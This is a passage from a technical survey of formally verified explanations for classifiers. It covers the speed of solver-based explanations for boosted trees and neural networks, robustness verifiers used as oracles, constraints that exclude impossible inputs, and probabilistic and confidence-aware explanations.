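Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 experiments covered 3,755 predictions from boosted-tree models with 50 trees per class, so the largest models had 550 trees. The datasets had between 7 and 60 features, and the largest encoding had 102,611 clauses. On a laptop, finding one AXp took 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds, and no run reached the five-minute limit. These times exclude encoding the model, which happens once per dataset.

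*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports times for random forests, comparing PyXAI's sufficient reasons, which it finds with a SAT solver, with Anchors:

| Dataset | PyXAI, seconds | Anchors, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.81 | 5.43 |
| Autism | 0.11 | 12.52 |
| Breast | 0.08 | 25.64 |
| Cars | 0.39 | 5.89 |
| Census | 15.70 | not reported |
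| COMPAS | 1.45 | 4.04 |
| Credit Australia | 0.12 | 15.89 |

The solver was faster on all six datasets that had times for both methods, even though Anchors only estimates precision from samples. In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva also found that their SAT method was on average more than ten times as fast as Anchors. The time can vary widely between datasets, and Census took almost 200 times as long as Breast.

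Difficulty depends on the task as well as the model. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list, for each of their 3,755 predictions, every counterexample that changes as few features as possible. This time, 428 runs reached the five-minute limit. The median among the runs that finished was 19 counterexamples, but one prediction had 17,697.

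## Checking explanations of neural networks

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues computed the first abductive explanations of neural networks, in experiments on networks with about 20 ReLU units. Four years later, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) still reported a limit of a few tens of units for explanations that cover the whole feature space, while an image classifier can have hundreds of thousands of units.

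Newer methods compute whole-space explanations faster, but for networks of about the same size as before. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) adds a quick test before each call to the solver. The test works through the network layer by layer and calculates a range that contains every value each neuron can take. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the method can drop the feature being tested from the explanation without calling the solver. Otherwise, it uses the ranges to simplify the solver's constraints. The times below are totals for all the instances. MNIST is a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

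| Dataset | Network | Instances | 2019 method, seconds | With the added test, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 layers of 3 neurons | 15 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Sonar | 6 layers of 8 | 21 | 16.5 | 31.8 |
| Digits | 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST | 4 layers of 8 | 20 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

The test made the method about nine times as fast on the Digits network but slowed it down on several simpler ones. The largest network in the experiments had only about 100 neurons. For larger networks, researchers usually guarantee an explanation only for inputs close to the instance.

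### A guarantee near the instance

A set of features X is a *distance-restricted* weak AXp if it meets this condition for a chosen distance ε (epsilon):

> for all x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and x is within distance ε of v, then κ(x) = κ(v).

It is a distance-restricted AXp if no feature can be removed.

In the sixteen-input classifier, we can measure distance by counting the features whose values differ. Four inputs are at distance 1 from the instance 1111: 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Only 1011 has class 0, and it differs from the instance in feature 2. Fixing feature 2 therefore rules out the only counterexample, so {2} is an AXp at distance 1. At distance 2, the input 0110 is a counterexample to {2}, because it has x₂ = 1 and class 0. The AXps at distance 2 are {1,2} and {2,4}, the same as for the whole feature space.

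The explanation {2} at distance 1 means that changing any one of the other three features leaves the class at 1, but not that every input with x₂ = 1 has class 1. Dropping the distance limit can even make two correct explanations contradict each other. At distance 1, the class of 0110 has the AXp {1,4}, so x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0 are enough for class 0 within that distance. If we read both explanations as general rules, {1,4} gives 0110 class 0 and {2} gives it class 1.

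As with samples, restricting the inputs can exclude counterexamples but can't add any, so a weak AXp for the whole input space is also sufficient within any distance of the input being explained.

ViTaX, the tool in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, produces a different kind of verified explanation. It highlights features and proves that changing them by up to ε, with all the others fixed, doesn't switch the model's prediction to one particular class chosen by the user. Because the highlighted features are the ones that vary, they are not a sufficient reason for the prediction.

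### Choosing the distance

The explanation can depend on ε and the distance measure. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real-valued features. The class is 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ + x₃ is at most 4x₁, and the instance is (1, 1, 1). Over the whole space, the only AXp contains all three features, because changing any one of them enough can change the class.

Suppose ε is 1.5 and distance is the total change across all features. With x₁ fixed at 1, x₂ + x₃ can reach only 3.5, which is below the limit of 4, so {1} is sufficient. If distance is instead the largest change in any single feature, x₂ and x₃ can both rise to 2.5, for a sum of 5. Then {1} is not sufficient, and the explanation must also include feature 2 or feature 3.

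| Distance measure | AXps at ε = 1 | AXps at ε = 1.5 | AXps at any ε above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | {1} | {1} | {1,2,3} |
| Largest single change | {1} | {1,2} and {1,3} | {1,2,3} |

Experiments on images usually measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, all the free pixels can change by up to 0.05 at the same time, but a black pixel can't turn white. An explanation of why the model classifies an image as a "7" therefore doesn't cover a 7 drawn elsewhere in the image. At ε = 1, the free pixels can take any value, so the guarantee covers the whole feature space again.

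An explanation can be short because ε was small or because the network is robust. If no change within ε alters the class, even the empty set is sufficient. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained two networks trained on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Explanations averaged 352 features for the smaller network at ε = 0.05 and 287 for the larger one at ε = 0.1. The larger network's explanations were shorter even though ε was larger, apparently because that network was more robust. Explanation sizes are therefore hard to compare between experiments that use different networks or values of ε.

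### Robustness verifiers as oracles

The distance limit turns the counterexample query into a search for an adversarial example:

> Is there an x within distance ε of v such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)?

Many research groups have built verifiers that answer this question with no features fixed, because it tells them whether a network is robust. Huang and Marques-Silva show that any such verifier can serve as an oracle for explanations if it meets three requirements:

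- It can hold chosen features at the instance's values.
- Every adversarial example it returns is genuine.
- It finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

The type of model doesn't matter, so progress in robustness verification also makes explanations easier to compute.

A small ε makes the query easier because it leaves fewer cases to consider. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum has the same sign for all allowed inputs, the unit is linear over those inputs. The verifier has to consider two cases only for *undecided* units, whose sums can have either sign. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, and a larger ε usually means more undecided units.

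Leading verifiers handle these cases by *branch and bound*:

1. Run an adversarial attack, which adjusts the input step by step to make another class win. If it succeeds, return the counterexample.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the *margin*, the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the bound is positive, this case is proved.
3. Otherwise, split the case in two by choosing an undecided unit and assuming first that its sum is positive and then that it is negative. Repeat the steps for both.

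The deletion algorithm described earlier finds a distance-restricted AXp in one query per feature when it uses a verifier as the oracle. Huang and Marques-Silva tested this with the verifier Marabou on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLU units, more than ten times as many as the whole-space methods could handle. They computed explanations for three random inputs per network, at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, and allowed up to 4,800 seconds per query. Explanations took longer to compute at the larger distance. These networks have only five input features, so each explanation needed five queries, while one for an MNIST image would need 784.

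### Fewer and faster queries

VeriX, a tool from 2023, applies the deletion algorithm to images one pixel at a time. Its successor VeriX+, from 2024, tests groups of pixels. If the verifier can't prove that a group is unnecessary, VeriX+ splits it in half and tests each half, down to single pixels if needed. For a given order of pixels, this gives the same explanation as testing them one by one, but often with fewer queries.

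The two tools also test the pixels in different orders. For each pixel, VeriX+ calculates how far the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel changed, and it starts with the pixels for which this fall is smallest. When De Palma and colleagues compared the two orders on small networks with 20 ReLU units, the explanations for MNIST averaged 91 features with VeriX's order and 72 with VeriX+'s. For traffic signs, the averages were 737 and 357.

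De Palma and colleagues' own algorithm, FaVeX, starts with groups but switches permanently to single features after the first single feature that it can't free. It also reuses work from one query to the next in two ways:

- It starts branch and bound from the cases into which the previous query had already split the problem.
- It starts the adversarial attack from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous query, and varies only the newly freed features.

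The table gives averages over 100 images. All three methods use the same verifier, so the VeriX and VeriX+ columns give results for their search strategies rather than for the original tools. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

| ReLU units | Dataset | ε | Features in explanation | One by one (VeriX), seconds | Groups (VeriX+), seconds | FaVeX, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
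| 20 | MNIST | 0.1 | 70.9 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352.3 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | MNIST | 0.2 | 82.7 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287.0 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204.2 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

Most of the improvement came from the faster attack. Testing in groups helps less when the explanation is long, because most groups then contain a pixel that has to stay, and the queries about those groups are wasted. On larger networks, De Palma and colleagues found that testing pixels one by one was usually quicker than using groups throughout.

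### When the verifier cannot decide

Given enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. An *incomplete* verifier may do neither. Its proofs are still valid, but its failure to prove a claim doesn't mean the claim is false.

Calculating ranges, as Gomes and colleagues do, is a simple incomplete method, and their example network shows why it fails. The network has two inputs, with x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The two hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Class A has the score h₁ + h₂, and class B has the score h₁ − h₂.

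The explanation {1} is correct for the instance x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2, which has class A. With x₁ fixed at 0.6, h₁ is 0.6 + x₂ and h₂ is 0.6 − x₂, so the score of A is always 1.2, while the score of B is 2x₂, which is at most 1.0.

The range method can't prove it. It calculates that h₁ is between 0.8 and 1.1 and h₂ is between 0.1 and 0.4. Adding the lower limits shows only that A scores at least 0.9, which is less than B's maximum of 1.0. But h₁ is 0.8 only when x₂ is 0.2, and h₂ is 0.1 only when x₂ is 0.5, so A can never score 0.9. The method misses this because it treats the neurons as if they could vary independently. If x₁ is 0.7 instead, the same calculation shows that A scores at least 1.1 and B at most 1.0, which is enough for a proof.

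Gomes and colleagues send the undecided cases to a complete solver, so their final explanations have no redundant features. Without one, the deletion algorithm has to keep every feature the verifier can't prove unnecessary, so its result is correct but may be only a weak AXp.

A time limit has the same effect, because it makes a complete verifier incomplete in practice. De Palma and colleagues ran the standard algorithm on an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLU units, with ε = 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per query. The explanations took about four hours each and averaged 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples, so each of those pixels was kept because a query timed out. The explanations were correct, but there was no evidence that any particular pixel was necessary.

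De Palma and colleagues therefore propose that the algorithm still include undecided features in the explanation but let them vary in later queries. This gives the verifier a larger space to search for counterexamples. They illustrate this with a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features.

| Feature | Standard algorithm | Undecided features stay free in later queries |
|---|---|---|
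| 1 to 5 | unnecessary | unnecessary |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout | timeout |
| 8 | unnecessary | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout | counterexample |
| Explanation | {6,7,9} | {6,7,8,9} |

De Palma and colleagues consider features with counterexamples more important than undecided ones, but a counterexample here doesn't prove that a feature is necessary. For example, the standard run proved that {6,7,9} is sufficient, so feature 8 is redundant in the longer explanation even though it has a counterexample. That counterexample must also change feature 7, which the explanation holds fixed.

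On larger networks, the new version was three to eight times as fast, and its explanations were less than 3% longer. These figures are averages over ten images on the smaller network and three on the larger one. Both networks were trained to be robust.

| ReLU units | Dataset | ε | Standard: features | Standard: seconds | New version: features | With a counterexample | New version: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
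| about 25,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 247.8 | 2,690 | 254.7 | 160.3 | 613 |
| about 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 8,984 | 462.1 | 210.4 | 1,151 |
| about 230,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 452.0 | 14,318 | 456.7 | 207.3 | 4,447 |
| about 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 25,487 | 733.3 | 467.0 | 6,533 |

### Checking a smaller network first

Another way to save time is to run most of the queries on a simplified network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, build one by merging neurons that behave similarly for the allowed inputs. The merged network gives each class a range of scores instead of a single score, and the range always contains the original network's score. To test whether a feature is necessary, the algorithm does the following:

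1. Free the feature and check the merged network. If the predicted class's lowest score is at least as high as every other class's highest score, the remaining features are sufficient for the original network too, so drop the feature.
2. Otherwise, take a counterexample from the merged network and run it on the original. If the original network also changes its class, keep the feature.
3. If the original network doesn't change its class, the counterexample is *spurious*. Split some of the merged neurons apart and try again.

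Splitting neurons makes the ranges narrower. If necessary, the algorithm keeps splitting until it has restored the original network, so the guarantee that no feature is redundant still holds despite the merging.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons and three inputs, each between 0 and 1. For the instance (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2.

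| Fixed features | Hidden neurons | Class 1 range | Class 2 range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2,3} | all three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| {3} | all three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| {3} | two merged, one separate | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

In the second row the ranges overlap, although feature 3 is in fact sufficient. Separating one neuron is enough to prove it.

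Bassan and colleagues compared their merging method with standard deletion on the original network, using the verifier CORA for both. Without a time limit, both methods reach the same explanation, but merging took 36% to 56% less time. With a limit, merging had dropped many more features before it stopped.

| Dataset | Standard, seconds | Merging, seconds | Time limit, seconds | Standard: features at the limit | Merging: features at the limit |
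|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

Most decisions about features came from the smaller networks. A user can also stop early and keep the current explanation, which is already sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

### Freeing many features with one calculation

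Two features that can each be freed on their own can't always be freed together. For 1111 in the sixteen-input classifier, we can free feature 1 or feature 4 but not both, because {1,4} is a CXp. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by calculating how much each feature could contribute to a change of class.

Their method uses an incomplete verifier that produces linear bounds. For every class other than the predicted one, the verifier calculates an upper bound on that class's score minus the predicted class's score. The prediction is safe as long as these bounds stay at or below 0. The method measures each bound's margin below 0 at the instance, and for each feature, the most that changing it within ε could raise the bound. It can free a whole group of features if the sum of these increases is within the margin for every class.

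Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features and two other classes:

| | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| Feature 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| Feature 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| Budget | 10 | 20 | |

FAME frees the features with the smallest shares first. Features 3 and 1 together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second, so it can free both. Adding feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, which is over the budget, so feature 2 stays fixed. Finding the largest group is NP-hard when there are more than two classes, but this rule came within nine features of the best answer on average in a single round.

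The bounds are loose if every pixel can change at once. FAME therefore first calculates them for inputs in which only a limited number of pixels change, and frees at most that many. It then recalculates the bounds and looks for another group to free, repeating this until it finds no more. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one by one. The explanation may still contain pixels that a complete verifier could remove, so the user can pass it to VeriX+ for a final check.

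The next table compares FAME with VeriX+ using Marabou. The distance was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The averages exclude images for which the network was already robust. Each fully connected network has 20 ReLU units.

| Network | VeriX+: features | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: features | FAME: seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: features | FAME, then VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
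| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks. The paper also describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they were about 6% larger. On the other three networks, they were smaller even before the final check. This is possible because VeriX+'s explanations are subset-minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible.

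Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on CIFAR-10 images with 1,024 pixels and ε = 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed 5.5 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving 548 in the explanation. The paper reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, but the last step of that procedure can only free more pixels, so the two averages can't describe the same set of images. By either figure, the explanation contains more than half of the image, and we can't tell how many of those pixels are redundant without a complete verifier that can handle the network.

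## Which inputs should count as counterexamples

Suppose a hospital's classifier clears a drug for every patient whose record says they aren't pregnant and for nobody else. It ignores the field for sex. A male patient asks why the classifier cleared him, and the answer is "because you are a man". The feature space contains every combination of values, so a solver will refute this explanation with a pregnant man, whom the classifier wouldn't clear.

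One can object that this refutation has no bearing on any patient the hospital expects to see. Impossible inputs can make up almost all of the feature space. If a dataset stores the month as twelve yes-or-no features, there are 4,096 possible combinations, but only 12 represent months. The training data contain none of the others, so the classes the model gives them are accidental.

Counting inputs that never occur as counterexamples makes explanations longer, because the explanations then have to exclude those inputs. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs, A and B, that doctors never prescribe together. Adding "and not B" to "the patient takes A" therefore gives no further information.

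How a classifier happens to treat impossible inputs can also determine which explanations are correct. Suppose a second classifier clears all men, pregnant or not, and all women who aren't pregnant. It would treat the hospital's expected patients the same way as the first, but "because you are a man" would be a correct explanation only for the second. Gorji and Rubin think that two classifiers that agree on every possible input should have the same explanations.

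### Excluding impossible inputs

The most direct reply is to ignore inputs that can't occur. Let C be a set of *constraints*, such as "no man is pregnant", that the instance itself satisfies. A set of features X is a weak AXp under C if the following holds:

> for all x in the feature space that satisfy C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The solver's query stays the same except that C is added. Adding features to X still can't break the guarantee, so the deletion algorithm still works and the duality between AXps and CXps still holds. Distance limits also exclude inputs, but they can keep an impossible input that is near the instance and exclude a realistic one that is further away.

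In the classifier with sixteen inputs, 1001, 1010 and 1011 refuted {1} as an explanation of 1111. Suppose we know that whenever feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off, features 3 and 4 are off too. This rule excludes exactly those three inputs. The other five inputs with x₁ = 1 all have class 1, so {1} is now an AXp, and feature 2 is redundant in {1,2}. {2} is no longer a contrastive explanation (CXp), because changing only feature 2 gives 1011, which the rule excludes. Changing features 1 and 2 together gives 0011, which the rule allows and which has class 0, so {1,2} becomes a CXp.

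Gorji and Rubin tried constraints on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. The tree's features include a yes-or-no feature for each of seven age groups, and the constraints require exactly one of these to apply. For one patient, the explanations were:

| Source of the explanation | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Path through the tree | eye category 1, pupil category 1, motor category 5, not age group 6, not age group 7 |
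| AXp without constraints | pupil category 1, motor category 5, not age group 6, not age group 7 |
| Shortest AXp with constraints | pupil category 1, motor category 5, age group 1 |

The shortest explanation covers patients in one age group, whereas the four-condition explanation is more general and covers five. Both are correct under the constraints, and Gorji and Rubin see no reason to prefer either without knowing whether the user wants brevity or generality.

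Ignoring the impossible inputs is equivalent to giving them the same class as the instance. If the method gives them the other class instead, every explanation must exclude all of them. For the same patient, this produced an explanation that listed the patient's category for every categorical feature and also ruled out all the other categories.

### Explanations that follow from the constraints

Constraints can make an explanation correct even when the classifier doesn't use the features the explanation mentions. Once we exclude pregnant men, "because you are a man" correctly explains the hospital's decision, but only because being a man implies not being pregnant. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* calls such explanations superfluous.

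An instance can have a great many superfluous AXps. The paper describes a classifier that tests only the last of n yes-or-no features, under a constraint that this feature is on exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are on. With 21 features, having any ten of the first 20 on guarantees that the last one is on. An instance with every feature on therefore has 184,756 superfluous AXps, plus one that contains only the last feature. Without the constraint, the last feature alone is the only AXp.

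Gorji and Rubin found a milder form of this in a tic-tac-toe classifier that predicts whether X has won. One position had eight explanations without constraints and 46 with constraints describing legal play. X had filled the top row, but one of the 46 explanations includes only three particular empty squares and the O in the bottom-right corner. In a legal game those four squares are enough for the prediction, although none of them contains an X.

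*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* addresses this by comparing *coverage*, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. It discards an explanation if another correct one covers all the same inputs and more. In the hospital example, "not pregnant" covers all the men and also many women, so it replaces "man". In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

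This comparison is hard to compute. Testing whether a weak AXp passes it is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class that results from swapping "yes" and "no" in the Σ₂ᵖ questions described earlier. The comparison also can't distinguish between features when the constraints make each one determine the other. For example, if two features always have the same value, explanations that use one or the other cover the same inputs. The strictest version of the method keeps one of these explanations arbitrarily, so the user may see the feature that the classifier ignores.

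### Learning constraints from data

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract the constraints from the training data. Their program removes the class column, then uses a MaxSAT solver to find if-then rules for each value of each feature that predict this value and hold in every row. In the Adult income data, for example, it can find that every husband is married, so an explanation that includes "husband" doesn't also need "married".

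Yu and colleagues tested this on 62 versions of 24 public datasets. With a limit of five feature values per rule, the program found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset. On average, a rule held for about 99% of the rows the program hadn't used.

The rules made abductive explanations shorter and contrastive ones longer. These are the average sizes of the smallest explanations for boosted trees:

| Dataset | AXp without rules | AXp with rules | CXp without rules | CXp with rules |
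|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| COMPAS | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

The longer contrastive explanations are more realistic. In one of the paper's examples, a simple model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship field is "not in family". Changing only his marital status to "married" would change the prediction, but it would break the rule that men who are not in a family are separated, so both fields have to change.

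Yu and colleagues also used the rules to check explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors. LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight, so they took the features whose weights supported the prediction as the explanation. The models were decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees, and *binarized* neural networks, whose weights have only two possible values. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that were correct.

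| Tool | Decision lists | With rules | Boosted trees | With rules | Binarized networks | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 | 31.1 | 38.3 | 60.6 | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 | 91.7 | 72.9 | 93.8 | 58.9 | 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.0 | 73.9 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 6.6 | 70.1 |

On these averages, about two thirds of the Anchors explanations that failed the original check passed the new one, because every counterexample to them broke at least one extracted rule. The objection about impossible inputs is therefore a serious one for figures that count the whole feature space. But it doesn't explain all the failures, since more than a quarter of the Anchors explanations and between 39% and 69% of LIME's still failed the new check.

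SHAP's high scores also call for some caution, because adding features to an explanation can only help it pass, and most of the correct explanations from all three tools contained redundant features.

### When a rule is false

If a rule is false, the solver skips inputs that can occur, and it may then prove an explanation that a real case would refute. This can easily happen. The rule that let {1} count as an explanation holds for all seven points of the earlier sample, but only because 1000 is the one sampled input with feature 1 on and feature 2 off. A program that learned rules from this sample could adopt it based on that single row.

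Learned rules can thus bring back the problem with sample-based explanations. If the rules excluded every input outside the data, the constrained AXps would be exactly the sample-based ones. Limiting the length of the rules prevents this, and Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do badly on held-out data.

Even if each rule is about 99% accurate, a set of about 2,000 rules can produce many failures. If each rule fails on 0.9% of new rows, a new row breaks about 18 rules on average, although a few unusual rows may account for most of the failures. The solver treats a real input as impossible if it breaks even one rule.

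A worse problem arises if the instance itself breaks a rule. Fixing the features in that rule then excludes every permitted input, so the solver can find no counterexample and would "prove" any prediction. The definition avoids this by requiring the instance to satisfy C, but a tool has to check that it does.

Yu and colleagues also show how to find which rules an explanation depends on. Their algorithm first checks the explanation without any rules. If that check fails, the algorithm restores all the rules and removes them one at a time, keeping only those that the proof needs. A user can then read the short list of remaining rules, which might include "every husband is married", and reject the explanation if one of them is wrong.

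Even "no man is pregnant" would be a risky rule for a hospital, because transgender men can be pregnant and a clerk can tick the wrong box. The classifier will still return a decision for a record that breaks the rule. Constraints that follow from how a program stores the data, such as "exactly one month applies", are much safer. PyXAI's domain theory contains constraints of this kind and is involved in a dispute over that tool's correctness.

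### Allowing some exceptions

Another reply is to keep all the inputs but tolerate a few counterexamples. A set X is *δ-sufficient* if its precision, the probability that Anchors estimates, is at least a threshold δ between 0 and 1. When δ = 1, this is the definition of a weak AXp, provided that every input has a positive probability.

Allowing a small share of counterexamples can shorten an explanation considerably. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree with three features, two of which are needed to guarantee a particular prediction. One of those two preserves the prediction for 15 of the 16 matching inputs (93.75%), so it is enough by itself when the required share δ is 0.93.

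The drawback is that sufficiency is no longer monotone. In the classifier with sixteen inputs, suppose all inputs are equally likely. Eight inputs match 1111 on {1}, and five of them have class 1, so {1} has a probability of 0.625. Four inputs match on {1,3}, and only 1110 and 1111 have class 1, so the probability falls to 0.5. At δ = 0.6, {1} is an acceptable explanation and {1,3} isn't. Fixing feature 3 excludes one counterexample, 1001, but also excludes three inputs with class 1.

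The deletion algorithm relies on this never happening. An example in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* has three features and a classifier that gives class 0 when exactly two of them are on, and class 1 otherwise. The instance is 111, which has class 1.

| Fixed features | Matching inputs with class 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| any two | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
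| any one | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| none | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |

At δ = 0.6, the algorithm can't drop any single one of the three features, so it returns all three, even though the empty set would have been enough. To be sure that a set of nine features is minimal, we may now have to examine all 511 proper subsets instead of just the nine that leave out one feature.

Izza, Huang and colleagues therefore settle for *locally minimal* explanations, from which no single feature can be dropped. The deletion algorithm still finds these, and it takes polynomial time for decision trees because the probabilities are easy to calculate from the paths. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva report in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) that 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations in earlier experiments on decision trees were also subset-minimal, so the problem in the table seems to be rare for trained trees.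 For binarized neural networks, where exact counting is too slow, they estimate the probabilities by sampling or approximate counting. Their explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than AXps.

### Which distribution

A probability depends on what the free features are likely to be. The same explanation, {1}, gets quite different results:

| How the matching inputs are chosen | Share with class 1 | Probability |
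|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the whole feature space | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| By Anchors, from the seven sampled points | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |
| From the seven sampled points themselves | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Uniformly from the inputs that the rule about features 1 and 2 allows | 5 of 5 | 1 |

If 1001 made up nine tenths of the real inputs with x₁ = 1, the probability would be at most 0.1.

Izza, Huang and colleagues assume that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. This makes counting possible but doesn't answer the original objection, because a pregnant man is then as likely as a pregnant woman. Bassan and colleagues also consider probabilities taken directly from a dataset, which preserve the connections between features. But few rows may match a long explanation, as with {2,4} in the seven-point sample.

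The problem affects many tests that check explanations by filling in missing features. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of text, images, tables and graphs in which the results depended on how the researchers filled in those features. The paper adds that when explanations are pieces of text or parts of a graph, realistic inputs can refute all of them. For example, the negative review "not great" contains the positive review "great".

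The probability also doesn't show who the exceptions are. Suppose a bank explains a refusal with a rule that holds for 95% of matching applicants. The bank could still be accepting every matching applicant from one favoured group, if that group makes up 5% of matching applicants.

### Requiring more than the same class

An AXp allows matching inputs to come very close to another class, as in the earlier Adult example, so some users need a stronger guarantee. Chagas and colleagues call the worst score among all matching inputs the *minimum confidence threshold* of an explanation. Their *confidence-aware* explanations must keep this score at or beyond a limit τ that the user chooses. A counterexample is then any matching input whose score falls short of τ, even if its class is the same.

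The small earthquake model from earlier illustrates this. For a site with a score of 0.25, the distance to the slope was sufficient by itself, with a worst score of 0.1. If we require a score of at least 0.2, the distance is no longer enough. Adding the groundwater depth doesn't help, because weak shaking can still bring the score down to 0.1. Adding the strength of the shaking instead raises the worst score to 0.25, so the confidence-aware explanation is distance and shaking.

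Unlike a probability, the worst score can't get worse when we fix more features, because fixing features only removes inputs. The deletion algorithm therefore still returns a minimal explanation. No explanation can meet a limit stricter than the instance's own score, because the instance always matches its own explanation.

Chagas and colleagues tested this on boosted trees for four datasets, with 100 predictions per class. The table gives averages for one of the two classes. In the last two columns, τ was 75% of the instance's score.

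| Dataset | Model's confidence in the instance | Guaranteed by AXp | Features in AXp | Guaranteed by confidence-aware explanation | Features in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

The paper calls the extra length modest, but it measures that length against the total number of features in the dataset. The explanations for Mushroom were more than twice as long as the AXps.

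A better guarantee doesn't always need more features. Depending on the dataset and class, between 1% and 34% of predictions had another explanation of the same length with a better worst score, so the method computes a new explanation instead of extending the old one. In the Adult example, with τ at half the instance's score, the new explanation left out occupation and age, had six features instead of five, and guaranteed 89% instead of 51%.

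"Confidence" here means the model's own score, and a model can be confident and wrong. The worst score may also come from an impossible input. Adding constraints to exclude such inputs could only raise the worst score or leave it unchanged, so the two approaches would work well together.

### What an applicant, an auditor and a developer can conclude

If unemployment explains the client's loan refusal over the whole feature space, he knows that the classifier will refuse him as long as he has no job, whatever else he changes. If the explanation holds under constraints, he can conclude the same, provided that the constraints are true and his future application satisfies them. An explanation with δ = 0.95 doesn't settle his case, because larger savings might make him one of the exceptions. From a confidence-aware explanation, he also learns that no change to the other features would even bring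 him close to approval.

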